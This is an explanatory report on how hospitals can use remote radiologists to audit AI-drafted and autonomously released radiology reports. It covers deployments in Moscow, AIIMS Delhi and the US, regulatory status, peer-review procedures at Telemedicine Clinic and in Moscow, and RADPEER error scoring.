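# Auditing AI-Generated Radiology Reports with Remote Radiologists

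## AI-written radiology reports and what a remote audit checks

A radiology report is a written interpretation of a medical image such as an X-ray, CT scan or mammogram. Until recently, radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading these images, wrote every report. Software now drafts some, and in a few places results reach the clinician or patient without a radiologist having read the images. A report is AI-generated if software wrote its findings from the image. The term excludes reports where software only typed up or tidied a radiologist's dictation.

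A remote audit estimates how often such reports are wrong. A hospital sends a sample of cases to radiologists who work elsewhere. These radiologists read the images, compare their findings with the report, score the differences and return their results. Radiologists have long used the same kind of network to read images remotely for ordinary reporting, a practice called teleradiology.

### From image to report

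A clinician orders an examination and gives a reason for it. A radiographer takes the images, which go to a digital archive, and the study is added to a worklist. A radiologist opens the study, looks at any earlier images, and dictates a report. The report usually has a findings section, which describes what is visible, and an impression, which interprets the findings in a few lines. Once the radiologist signs the report, it enters the patient's record, and any later correction is made in an addendum.

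Most AI in radiology does not write report text. Radiology accounted for 1,094 of the 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed by December 2025, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), and the typical radiology tool does one narrow job. Vara, a Berlin company that makes mammography software, distinguishes computer-aided detection, which marks a region for the radiologist to look at, from computer-aided diagnosis, which also assigns the region a category or a level of suspicion. Qure.ai's qXR-Detect, a recent computer-aided detection product, draws boxes around suspicious areas on a chest X-ray (Imaging Technology News, 2026). Even a product derived from a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, may not write reports. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall,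 2026) describes a newly cleared one that only detects and locates abnormalities.

Report-drafting software produces text in more than one way. According to its maker, a2z Radiology AI, the CT product a2z-Drafter checks for 182 defined findings and outputs a structured list, which the hospital's reporting system can turn into draft sentences. A vision-language model composes the sentences itself. Developers train it on images paired with radiologists' reports, and the imaging chain SimonMed (2026) describes one model trained on more than 5 million such pairs. The software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) takes in earlier images, earlier reports and the patient's clinical history as well as the current image.

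A report gives an auditor more to check than a box on an image, which is a claim about only one spot. A report contains many claims, and many of them are about absence. The wording of a phrase like "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lung) doesn't show whether it is based on this patient's image or on how often the phrase occurs in the training reports, so an auditor has to look at the image to tell.

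### When a radiologist signs every draft

In the most cautious arrangement, the software drafts the report, and a radiologist edits it and approves the signed version. The largest example with published numbers is in the United States. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* states that the company's vision-language models had produced drafts for nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October 2026, averaging more than 37,000 a day. These are the company's own figures. The 100,000 daily reports in the headline also include ones that radiologists dictated and the software only arranged.

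Without an audit, noticing an error would fall first to the signing radiologist and then to the treating clinician. How much protection this gives depends on how closely the radiologist still looks. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, timed eight radiologists on 1,054 chest X-rays, first unaided and then, after a four-week gap, with an AI-sorted worklist and AI drafts. The median time from opening a study to finalising the report fell from 2.00 minutes to 0.53. For films in the normal category it fell to 0.20 minutes (twelve seconds), which is long enough to agree with a draft but perhaps not to search the film afresh. The unaided session always came first, so familiarity may explain part of the gain, and the timings don't show whether accuracy changed.

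Radiologists worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. In a June 2026 article that the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026) reposted, one radiologist asked whether her profession dilutes its expertise by accepting mediocre drafts. Drafts can also help radiologists find abnormalities they would otherwise miss. In Harrison.ai's internal validation, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, across 14 types of finding. An audit of signed reports therefore measures the combined performance of the software and the radiologist. To assess them separately, the hospital has to keep the drafts as well.

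### When software releases the normal results

Autonomous release means sending out a report, or just the result "normal", without a radiologist reading the images. In practice, it has mostly been used for normal results, and radiologists read everything else. Oxipit's *Knowledge hub* describes a public clinic in Lithuania, Šeškinės Poliklinika, where radiologists process over 2,700 chest X-rays a month. The company said in June 2025 that its software reports up to 80% of the clinic's routine, healthy cases by itself.

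According to HealthManagement (2026), software has sorted Moscow's chest X-rays into "normal" and "abnormal" since May 2024, under a mayoral decree. A "normal" report goes directly into the electronic record, where the doctor and patient can see it, and an "abnormal" image goes to a radiologist, who reports within 24 hours.

The best figures on this sorting come from researchers at the city's own telemedicine centre. Бажин, Васильев and colleagues (2026), in *Целесообразность двойного автоматизированного просмотра результатов рентгенологических исследований* (Bazhin and Vasilev, on whether double automated reading is worthwhile), start from a study of 575,549 preventive chest examinations between May and September 2024. Three commercial programs classed 315,491 of them (54.8%) as normal, and expert review then found 411 of those abnormal. The team had set all three programs to a sensitivity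 of 1.0, at which they should have flagged every abnormal film.

The published miss rate of 0.071% is 411 misses divided by all examinations. A clinician with a "normal" result needs the rate among results the software passed as normal, which is 0.13%, or about one in 770. About 290 of the misses were of types that the city's quality rules class as clinically significant, mainly areas of dense lung tissue and small opacities, which can be pneumonia, tuberculosis or a tumour. The count excludes any abnormality that the expert reviewers also overlooked.

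The 2026 paper estimates how many of the 411 missed cases a second program would have caught. In October 2024 the team ran each case through a different program from the one that had passed it. One program flagged a little over a third of its 358 cases, and another flagged none of its 53. Together they flagged 130 cases (31.6%), of which 74 were clinically significant. The paper also gives this total as 112, and its main result, a fall in the miss rate from 0.071% to 0.052%, follows from that figure. With 130, the rate would be 0.049%. Бажин and colleagues estimate that double reading could make the sorting 15 to 20% less effective, because two programs would have to pass each film. The 53 repeated misses also suggest that a second program should not be treated as an independent check.

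The accounts of Moscow conflict on whether the AI released results without a radiologist's report. HealthManagement describes live autonomous release from May 2024. Бажин and colleagues write that radiologists had interpreted and reported the examinations in their study, and that the automated analysis had no effect on anyone's care. They may mean only the later laboratory rerun. Or the city may have run the sorting alongside ordinary reporting for those months, in which case the 411 patients had a radiologist's report all along and the figures come from a trial run.

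Radiologists who read the films flagged as abnormal correct false alarms every day, but they never see a film that the software wrongly passed as normal. Without an audit, that leaves the treating doctor to notice the error, when a patient's symptoms conflict with a normal report. Most patients in preventive screening have no symptoms, so the error may surface only at the next examination or when symptoms appear.

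Vara uses automatic monitoring for its breast screening software, which won European certification in September 2026 to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when the numbers move outside set limits. These rates can reveal a problem at a site, but they can't identify an individual woman whose cancer the software missed. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* adds that the company's main published study, of 463,094 women in Germany, tested radiologists reading with AI support rather than the autonomous mode now certified.

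### When software releases everything

No confirmed case has come to light of a service that releases every AI-generated report unread. The nearest is at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in New Delhi. On 14 November 2025 an image of a five-year-old boy's chest X-ray report spread on social media. The report was apparently written by a machine and signed by an "AI radiologist". According to its disclaimer, reproduced in MedBound Times' *AIIMS Delhi's AI-Generated Radiology Reports*, the report was preliminary, for clinicians only and not for primary diagnosis, and neither the hospital nor Qure.ai vouched for its accuracy.

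AIIMS replied that its radiology department, which handles up to 1,000 radiographs a day, uses a clinically approved algorithm to triage chest X-rays. A radiologist reviews the X-ray if someone notices a discrepancy in the AI result, and also routinely reviews "select positive radiographs". Suvarankar Datta, a radiologist who trained at AIIMS and now researches AI, said the report was part of a legitimate research study.

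So the viral image does not show that AIIMS had replaced its radiologists, as some readers feared, but the hospital's own description is closer to full release than Moscow's. In Moscow every "abnormal" film goes to a radiologist, while at AIIMS, on this wording, only some positive films do, and a radiologist sees the rest only if someone notices a discrepancy. AIIMS did not say who would notice it, but in practice it would almost certainly be the treating clinician, who may lack the training to overrule a report on a child's chest. MedBound Times also relays that the algorithm aims for a high negative predictive value, the share of "normal" results that are truly normal. Even a mediocre tool scores well on this measure when few patients are ill, so a high value is limited reassurance.

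Full release may come elsewhere. SimonMed said in November 2026 that it was exploring autonomous chest X-ray reports using a model that is still investigational.

### What regulators had allowed by late 2026

In the United States, report drafting was still legally at the research stage despite its volume, and Mosaic produced its 8 million drafts under a research protocol. The FDA had given several drafting products its Breakthrough Device Designation, which is meant to speed up development and review. Cognita Chest X-Ray, from Mosaic's AI unit, received the designation in March (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray text for a radiologist's final approval, received it in June (AuntMinnie, *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*), and Harrison.ai's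 drafting software received it in November. The designation does not permit sale (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*), and Harrison.ai itself says that 16% of designated devices have ever won marketing authorisation.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarises an FDA discussion paper of 18 August 2026, in which the agency considers accepting more uncertainty before a generative AI product reaches the market and relying more on monitoring afterwards. The agency has not yet issued formal guidance. If it adopts this approach, audits of reports already in use would have to supply some of the evidence that now comes from pre-approval studies.

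The European Union has gone further. In November 2026, a2z-Drafter, which has no FDA clearance, received certification there for detection and report drafting on CT, with a physician reviewing the whole study. Two certified products, Vara's and Oxipit's ChestLink, handle part of the caseload without a radiologist. ChestLink takes high-confidence normal chest X-rays off the radiologist's list, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra to acquire AI radiology developer Oxipit*. Certification does not oblige anyone to use these products, and use in breast screening depends on national guidelines.

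Datta says that in India an AI report has no legal standing until a radiologist signs it. 5C Network's *Radiology AI* interprets the rules the same way, but the company has an interest in that interpretation because it has built its business on it. Its more than 400 radiologists sign every report on more than 20,000 scans a day.

### What the audit does, and what it is not

Suppose software released 10,000 normal results last month. The hospital draws a random sample in which every case had a known chance of selection, so it can use the sample's error rate to estimate the rate in all 10,000. It may add a triggered sample of cases flagged as suspicious, for example because two programs disagreed. The triggered sample will usually contain more errors per case, but the hospital can't use it to estimate the overall rate. A group of remote radiologists, called the audit pool, re-reads the cases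 and scores the reports, perhaps on RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's scale for agreement with an earlier reading.

A discrepancy occurs when an auditor reads the images differently from the report, and either could be right. Adjudication settles it through a third reader, a consensus or later clinical evidence such as a biopsy. The discrepancy counts as an error only if a stated reference standard contradicts the report, and the error is clinically significant only if it was likely to change the patient's treatment or outcome. The hospital can set an acceptance number in advance, which is the largest number of errors at which the whole batch still passes.

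Auditors also make mistakes. Their sensitivity is the share of real errors they catch, and their specificity is the share of correct reports they pass. Hospitals can measure sensitivity with seeded cases, which contain errors they already know about.

A remote audit differs from the signing radiologist's own check, though people easily confuse the two. The signing radiologist checks every report before release, usually after seeing the draft and while trying to clear a worklist. An audit comes later and reviews a sample of reports to estimate how often they contain errors. It will not help most patients whose reports fall outside the sample.

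A validation study before purchase resembles an audit more closely, because radiologists re-read images there too. *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes a large one, in which Mosaic Clinical Technologies ran its models on 237,905 past examinations. Panels of radiologists reviewed a random subset of the examinations in which the draft, the original report or both had flagged something, without knowing the source of each finding. On average, the models found about 40% more confirmed findings. But the panels did not review examinations in which neither the draft nor the original report had flagged anything, so the study could not detect abnormalities that both missed, which are the errors that matter most under autonomous release.

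Validation also describes one version of a product on one set of past cases. Vara writes that performance can drift with new hardware, new sites and a changing population. At SimonMed, a model's sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity, after the developers retrained it on the chain's own examinations. A hospital that had bought the untuned model based on a study done elsewhere could not have detected the gap without checking its own reports.

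Automated text scoring compares the generated text with a radiologist's report on the same image and counts shared phrases or findings. It is cheap and can cover every case, but it doesn't use the image, and a draft scores higher if it repeats the radiologist's mistakes. A related method checks the report for internal faults. 5C Network, for example, runs eight automated agents on each report to find contradictions, missing findings and incomplete impressions. A fluent, consistent report that describes an abnormal chest as normal will pass this kind of check.

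### Why the auditors work remotely

The most obvious reason to audit remotely is a shortage of radiologists. Hospitals adopt drafting software because they have too few radiologists, so they also have few to spare for checking its reports. 5C Network says India has one radiologist per 100,000 people, compared with one per 10,000 in developed countries. Remote auditing lets hospitals use radiologists from elsewhere, and the pool can be large. Moscow's reference centre, which does ordinary reporting remotely, reads over 130,000 studies a week.

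A remote network can also route brain or breast imaging to a specialist when a small hospital has none, but this does not always happen. According to HealthManagement's *Teleradiology Risk Depends on Context*, many teleradiologists work as generalists who cover brain, body and joints in a single shift.

The third attraction is independence. A radiologist with no ties to the hospital or the vendor has less reason to overlook errors in a report a colleague signed or a product an employer bought. Working remotely does not guarantee this independence. The Moscow centre, for example, runs the city's remote reading service, tests AI products, writes national standards for them, coordinates their introduction and publishes the studies of their performance.

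Remote readers often lack context, though the evidence for this comes from human teleradiology rather than audits of AI reports. HealthManagement reports that teleradiologists often work without complete records or direct access to the clinicians, and that one practice may cover more than 100 hospitals, each with its own communication system. In US malpractice claims, 35.6% of teleradiology cases involved a patient's death, compared with 19.7% of other cases. However, the cases were not matched, and remote readers do a lot of urgent night work, which may explain some of the difference. An auditor re-reading last month's scans avoids the night work and the time pressure but not the problem of missing records, which drafting software can make worse. If the software had the earlier scans and clinical history and the auditor has only the image, a correct sentence in the report may look fabricated.

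## Organising the audit pool and the path of a case

Radiologists were auditing one another's reports remotely well before software wrote any. Two published accounts, one from a European company and one from Moscow's health department, give enough detail to follow a case from the first reading to the verdict. Radiologists wrote all the reports in both systems, so the error rates reflect human errors, but much of the procedure also applies to AI-generated reports.

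### A second read before release at Telemedicine Clinic

Telemedicine Clinic, based in Barcelona, reads scans for hospitals in the UK, Sweden and Denmark. *Quality Assurance of a Cross-Border and Sub-Specialized Teleradiology Service* (Hetenyi, Goelz and colleagues, 2022), co-written by current and former staff, describes the company's quality checks. The company handled 673,215 cases in 2021.

Suppose a Swedish hospital sends a routine knee MRI. The company's software assigns it to a radiologist in the musculoskeletal section, who writes a report. The software also picks at least 5% of elective (non-emergency) reports at random for a second read. If it picks this one, the report is held until that read is done. Another radiologist from the same section opens the images with the first report in view and chooses one of five responses: full agreement, or a change that is not clinically relevant,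 possibly relevant, probably relevant or almost certainly relevant.

After either of the first two responses, the report goes straight to the hospital. After any of the other three, it goes back to the first reader. If the first reader accepts the change, the corrected version goes to the hospital. If not, both versions go to another radiologist, usually the head of the section, and the hospital receives nothing until the company has a consensus report.

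Emergency reports can't wait, so the company reviews a smaller share of them after release (2.6% in 2021). If the reviewer finds a clinically relevant disagreement, the company issues an addendum and informs the referring clinician.

In 2021, second readers checked 7.3% of elective CT and MRI reports. The company estimates that second reads of 5% of these reports account for about 1% of its costs, not counting the cost of the senior radiologists who run the system.

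The second readers recorded a disagreement of at least possible clinical relevance in 4% of the reports they checked. External auditors, reviewing random elective cases from 2018 to 2021, found mild inaccuracies with possible clinical consequences in 0–2%. The higher rate among second readers is surprising because one might expect colleagues to be more lenient than outsiders.

Hetenyi and colleagues attribute the higher internal rate to how second readers are told to grade. The company wants first readers to see and learn from changes to their reports, so section heads encourage second readers to choose "possibly relevant" when in doubt. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The external audits covered only musculoskeletal and neuroradiology cases, while the internal figure covers all elective sections. The company also second-reads every report by a new radiologist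 for two to six months, and any radiologist can request a second opinion on a difficult case. If the 4% includes those reads, it probably overstates the rate in ordinary reports. The external auditors may also have missed more, or been more lenient towards the company that engaged them.

Correction before release explains very little of the gap. If second readers review about 7% of reports and correct 4% of those, the error rate among released reports falls by only 0.3 percentage points.

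An earlier review by the company's own readers gives the paper's explanation some support. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Teleradiologist responds to audit of CT reports*, the company's UK medical adviser, George McInnes, describes 8,937 out-of-hours cases from 2016 that a second radiologist read without seeing the first report. Minor disagreements occurred in 5% of cases and moderate ones in under 2%, and there were no major ones. So internal readers can produce low rates too, at least with a different procedure, scale and mix of cases. To settle the question, the company would need internal and external readers to score the same reports on the same scale.

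### Remote experts in Moscow

Moscow's system links 75 municipal outpatient hospitals to one radiology network. *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* (Morozov, Guseva and colleagues, 2018) covers CT and MRI studies from August 2016 to September 2017. The team drew 23,199 of 380,515 studies (6.1%) at random, removed the patients' personal data and sent each study to two or three remote experts.

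The experts graded each study on a four-step scale: no discrepancy, general remarks on matters such as terminology, a clinically insignificant discrepancy, or a significant one that could affect treatment or quality of life. If an expert judged a discrepancy significant, the system sent the study to a second expert. If the second expert disagreed, a third from the same subspecialty decided. The paper does not describe a step at which the original radiologist replies. The programme later used the results to design training for radiologists and technicians with recurring problems.

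The experts found significant discrepancies in 6% of cases and insignificant ones in 19%. They also graded the quality of the scan, including the patient's position and the use of contrast, so not every fault they recorded was the report author's. An audit of software needs to record scanning faults and reporting errors separately, because they need different fixes.

Between the third quarter of 2016 and the third quarter of 2017, the rate of significant discrepancies fell from 6.4% to 2.8%. Morozov and colleagues credit the training and the daily support from specialists, but they had no control group of hospitals without the programme. The 2017 quarter was also larger. The paper reports 64 significant discrepancies in the 2016 quarter and 104 in the 2017 quarter, which implies about 1,000 and 3,700 studies. It dates the full workflow to December 2016, after the 2016 quarter had ended, so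 the early cases may have reached the experts by a different route.

If 6% of all 23,199 studies had a significant discrepancy, the rate in the months between the two quarters must have averaged between 6% and 7%. So the rate apparently stayed level for most of the year and then more than halved. A delayed effect of training could explain this, but so could a change in the experts, their grading or the mix of cases.

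### When the first reader is software

Telemedicine Clinic's procedure relies on a first reader who can respond when the second reader disagrees. That radiologist may point to an earlier scan the second reader overlooked, or may concede immediately, which avoids arbitration. Software can't do either, because running it again or asking a language model to justify a sentence it wrote only produces more text from the system under test.

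If a hospital drops the reply step, each mistake by an auditor is counted as a software error. Moscow's process adapts better because it doesn't rely on a reply. One auditor reads the case, and any discrepancy that might be clinically significant goes to a second auditor, with a third available if they disagree. This adds little work when such discrepancies are rare. If 4% of 1,000 audited reports have such a discrepancy, the second auditor reads 40 cases.

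Telemedicine Clinic's rule about doubtful changes is still a useful reason to get another opinion, but a doubtful case should count as an error only after adjudication. Otherwise the software's error rate will include cases that auditors flagged only out of caution.

If a radiologist signed the report, the hospital can still ask them about it. They can explain why they approved a sentence but not why the software wrote it, and they have a stake in the outcome.

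Better records can replace part of the missing conversation. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes that drafted text be labelled with its source, such as a measurement, an earlier report or the output of an AI model, and that the software flag unsupported claims. An auditor who sees that "nodule unchanged" rests on last year's report knows which scan to open. The label helps less when a vision-language model wrote the sentence directly from the image, since it may show only "AI model output". Even a complete label only identifies the source of a claim, so the auditor has to check the claim against the images.

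### Auditing the draft, the signed report or both

Unlike most human reports, a signed report that began as an AI draft has two authors, so the hospital has to decide which text the auditors score. The invented figures below show why this choice matters. They cover two hospitals that each sign 1,000 AI-drafted reports, and they assume at most one significant error per report.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
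|---|---:|---:|
| Drafts with a significant error | 60 | 20 |
| Draft errors the radiologist corrected | 45 | 5 |
| New errors the radiologist introduced | 5 | 5 |
| Signed reports with a significant error | 20 | 20 |

Two hospitals could have the same 2% error rate in their signed reports even if Hospital A had worse software than Hospital B. This would happen if A's radiologists caught 75% of the software's errors and B's caught 25%. If both hospitals switched to autonomous release, A's error rate would rise to 8% and B's to about 2.7%. An audit of drafts alone would rank the software correctly, but it would not show what clinicians receive. A hospital needs to have both the drafts and the signed reports scored to learn both.

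Most studies so far have scored one text or the other. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of preliminary AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. Each percentage is based on 8,580 ratings, but each case was rated several times, so there were fewer patients than ratings. Results like these are relevant to deciding whether AI reports can be released autonomously.

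The best example from live use is *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), which studied a model that drafts X-ray reports at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in the United States. Peer reviewers who did not know whether a report had started as an AI draft rated 800 signed reports, half from before the model's introduction and half written with it. They found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 16 of 11,980 reports written without the model and 17 of 11,980 written with it.

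The hospital had also logged every draft, and the median number of word changes radiologists made was 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. But this measure counts a change of style the same as adding a missed fracture, and the reviewers scored only the final text, so the study can't show how many dangerous errors the radiologists removed. The low addendum counts are weak evidence too, since an error gets an addendum only if someone notices it.

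In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring rescue. They used GPT-4 to write simulated drafts for 20 chest CTs and planted one to three errors in half of them. Three readers, two of them still in training, then produced signed reports from either a draft or a standard template. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with the drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team could have counted how many planted errors survived, but it reported only the total number of errors in the signed reports. The study's 59 reports were too few to rule out a harmful effect. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which makes drafting software.

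A hospital shouldn't assume that its radiologists will correct a bad draft. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The review reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The suggestions were diagnostic categories rather than report text, and the experimenters made them wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so accuracy may not fall by the same amount when radiologists review draft reports.

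Rescue can also work very well. *For the record* summarises a study of clinical notes made by speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those notes came from speech, not images, so the figures don't transfer to radiology. But the researchers could report the reduction only because they measured errors before and after review.

Auditing both the AI draft and the signed report takes less time than two separate audits, because the auditor reads the images once and compares both texts with them. The hospital must save the draft exactly as the radiologist first saw it, along with the software's version number. It should also choose cases after the radiologist has signed, so that nobody takes extra care over a report they know will be audited. If the software releases reports autonomously, the auditor has only one text to score.

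### Before or after release

Auditing reports before release, as Telemedicine Clinic's elective system does, protects the patients whose reports are sampled but does little for everyone else. If 400 of 10,000 reports contain an error, auditors who read a random 5% and catch every error they meet would correct about 20, and 380 would still go out. The hospital gets its estimate of the error rate whether the auditors read the reports before or after release.

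The delay also matters more with software, because a hospital that adopts autonomous release usually wants results within minutes, and a held report may wait hours for a remote reader. That may be acceptable for a routine screening X-ray, but not for a collapsed lung. Holding reports makes most sense in the first weeks of a new product or at a new site, when nobody knows the local error rate. Telemedicine Clinic similarly gives every report by a new radiologist a second read.

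Auditing after release lets the hospital batch cases and choose auditors with the right expertise. It also allows time for further clinical evidence, such as a follow-up scan or biopsy, which may resolve a disagreement that two readers could not settle themselves. However, a clinician may already have acted on an error before the audit finds it, so the audit needs a fast route for urgent findings.

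Someone must also have the authority to correct the record. Telemedicine Clinic issued the original report, so it can issue the addendum. When software releases a report on its own, no radiologist has signed it, so before the audit begins the hospital has to name one who can correct it. Remote auditors may be unable to do this, since many will have neither clinical privileges at the hospital nor access to its record system.

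### Who employs and pays the auditors

Colleagues are the easiest auditors to recruit. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) describes a scheme within one Canadian partnership. Software prompted ten radiologists to score an earlier report while they read the same patient's new scan. Using RADPEER, they found clinically significant discrepancies in 0.6% of 1,705 reports. They did not complete 24% of their assigned reviews, and one radiologist skipped 74%. If busy readers skip the difficult cases, the sample is no longer random, so the hospital should pay for auditing time and follow up missed reviews.

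In *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review*, Merritt and Baram-Clothier (2013) report that external academic radiologists reviewed over 12,600 readings by 42 radiologists in five practices and put the rate of significant errors at 3.5%, up to ten times the rates reported by internal RADPEER reviews. The work has appeared only as a conference abstract, and the organisation behind it has a stake in the comparison. The American Medical Foundation offers external reviews, on site or by teleradiology, and its *Peer Review of Radiology Services* presents the tenfold gap as evidence that they are more objective.

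Case mix explains part of the difference. The Canadian scheme left out CT and MRI, while the foundation's reviewers found their highest error rates in body imaging and neuroradiology, which rely heavily on both. But at Telemedicine Clinic, outside reviewers found fewer problems than the staff did. So a hospital can't take a high error rate as proof that its auditors are independent, or correct an internal rate by multiplying it by ten. It has to consider who had a reason to find or overlook errors.

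A company can also get a low discordance rate by relying on its customers to find discrepancies. *Auditing radiology reports* cites a US teleradiology provider with an average discordance rate of 1.0% across 124,870 cases, and notes that studies from large services like this depend on client sites to report discrepancies. A software vendor would be doing the same if it calculated its rate from customer complaints. That rate would be especially misleading under autonomous release, because nobody at the client site would have read the images.

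Vendors can use outside reviewers and still control much of an audit. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), independent subspecialists peer-reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports were drafted with Aidoc's tool. The blinding guards against favouritism in scoring, but Aidoc released the results itself, and a reader would still want to know who selected the cases, who paid the reviewers, and whether the company could have withheld a bad result.

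Public ownership doesn't remove the problem. Moscow's expert centre belonged to the same city health department as the hospitals it audited, so a poor result would have reflected on its own programme.

The hospital or an outside regulator should hold the audit contract and draw the sample. The vendor can supply technical information and contest a finding during adjudication, but it should not choose the auditors or see the sampled cases in advance. Auditors should be paid the same whether or not they find an error. The hospital should also ask whether the teleradiology company employing them uses the same drafting software or sells a competing product, since either could sway its auditors. Nobody should audit a report they signed, a rule that Huang and colleagues applied to their reviewers.

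### Access to earlier images and records

The strongest warning about missing context comes from a UK audit of human reports on emergency abdominal CT scans. AuntMinnieEurope's *Audit finds high discrepancy rate in teleradiologists reports* covers nearly 5,000 patients scanned in 2013. Major discrepancies, which changed or could have changed diagnosis or treatment, affected 8.7% of provisional reports by teleradiologists and 3.1% of those by onsite consultants. Among surgical patients, the teleradiologists' rate was 12.7%.

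David Howlett, who led the audit, pointed to missing patient records and earlier scans, and to complex studies outside the reader's field, rather than to any lack of skill among remote readers. Many of them work onsite by day and for a teleradiology company at night. McInnes, replying for Telemedicine Clinic, denied that location itself lowers quality but agreed that missing information does, and said his company has rules to make earlier images available. The audit can't separate the effect of missing information from that of night work or specialty, but Howlett and McInnes both blame the circumstances of the reading more than the distance.

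Auditors need at least the information the software had. The Northwestern model, for example, receives the current X-ray, one earlier study for comparison and the stated reason for the examination. Auditors should first check the report against these inputs, and then against any other relevant records the hospital holds. The first check shows whether the software read its inputs correctly, and the second shows whether the report was right about the patient. If a report passes the first check but fails the second, the hospital may need to send the software more information.

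If the hospital anonymises cases by removing every identifier, the auditor can't link a patient's scan this year to last year's. To preserve the link, the hospital can replace the name with a code that stays the same across the patient's studies, and keep the key that matches codes to names. The auditors also need someone at the hospital who can answer questions, because many of the records that would resolve a discrepancy won't be in the package they receive.

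### Matching auditors to cases

Telemedicine Clinic sends second reads only to radiologists in the same section, and Moscow's third expert shares the subspecialty of the case. A hospital that audits AI reports should also match auditors to cases by subspecialty, which may require a wide pool even for a single product. The Northwestern model, for example, drafts reports on X-rays of every part of the body, and one auditor could hardly be expert in all of them. A serious weakness in one area could also be missed in an average over all cases. Even among Telemedicine Clinic's specialised human readers, the rate of possibly relevant disagreement ranged from 2.9% to 5.6% between sections.

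Specialists may notice things that a competent general radiologist would not. Merritt and Baram-Clothier put such findings in a separate category, outside their 3.5% error rate. A hospital auditing software similarly needs to decide in advance how to count them. The specialist's standard is right for measuring how many abnormalities patients leave with undetected. But if the hospital wants to know whether the product can replace general reporting, it should not hold the software to that standard and then compare the result with general radiologists' ordinary error rates.

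### Licences, language and data across borders

Teleradiology companies generally use readers licensed where the patient is. Telemedicine Clinic's emergency readers work from Australia so that they can cover the European night during their day, but they hold European accreditation. McInnes says all the company's radiologists are on the UK's specialist register. In the United States, Natoe AI (2026), a teleradiology company whose radiologists start from AI-prepared drafts, says its readers are licensed in the states where the studies originate.

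These arrangements apply to reports that guide care. They also apply to audits before release, because the auditor's correction goes into the patient's report. It is less clear whether they apply to a later audit that only estimates an error rate, so the hospital should check the law in both places before it recruits. A later audit may still uncover an urgent finding, so a locally licensed radiologist should be available to act on it.

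Auditors also have to read the report in the same language as the clinician. Telemedicine Clinic delivers reports in its customers' own languages and provides language teaching and editing for radiologists who need it. Machine translation would widen the pool of auditors, but it could soften "probable fracture" into "possible fracture" and lead auditors to blame the reporting software for the translation error.

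Data protection law can restrict an audit even when the licences are in order. For patients in the European Union, letting an auditor in another country view the images can count as a transfer of personal data, even if the files never leave a European server. The hospital therefore needs a legal basis and a contract covering access, storage and deletion. Removing the patient's name from the file may not be enough, since some images have it printed in the picture itself. Hetenyi and colleagues describe how hard it is for a teleradiology service to learn what happened to its patients while complying with European privacy rules. If an audit relies on later biopsies or scans to settle disagreements, its organisers have to arrange access to them at the start, because permission to use the images may not extend to those results.

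## Defining and scoring errors in a machine-written report

Besides the images, the earlier scans and the report, an auditor needs a way to record errors. One option is RADPEER, which American radiologists have used to score one another for two decades. However, a RADPEER score depends partly on what a radiologist could reasonably have missed, which matters much less when software wrote the report.

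### RADPEER's change from four levels to three

The American College of Radiology (ACR) launched RADPEER in 2002 with four levels. As O'Keeffe and colleagues describe them, a reviewer gave a 1 for agreement. A 2 meant that the first reader had got a diagnosis wrong that radiologists would not usually make, a 3 that they should usually make it, and a 4 that they should almost always make it. The ACR later added a score of 0 for praise and an optional mark for clinical significance. The fourth level went in the revision presented by Goldberg-Stein, Frigini and colleagues, in *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates*. The current scores, as defined in ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, are:

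| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report |
| 2a | Understandable miss, unlikely to be clinically significant |
| 2b | Understandable miss, likely to be clinically significant |
| 3a | Radiologists should get this right most of the time; unlikely to be clinically significant |
| 3b | Radiologists should get this right most of the time; likely to be clinically significant |

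Reviewers can also attribute the more serious discrepancies to perception (the original radiologist didn't see the finding), interpretation (the radiologist saw it but misjudged it) or communication. ACR's *User Guide Admin* explains that the system holds any score of 2b or higher until the practice's committee has reviewed it, and the committee can change it. A successor, RADPEER QI, was due in summer 2026. ACR's *RADPEER* describes the successor's new tools for group learning but mentions no change to the scores.

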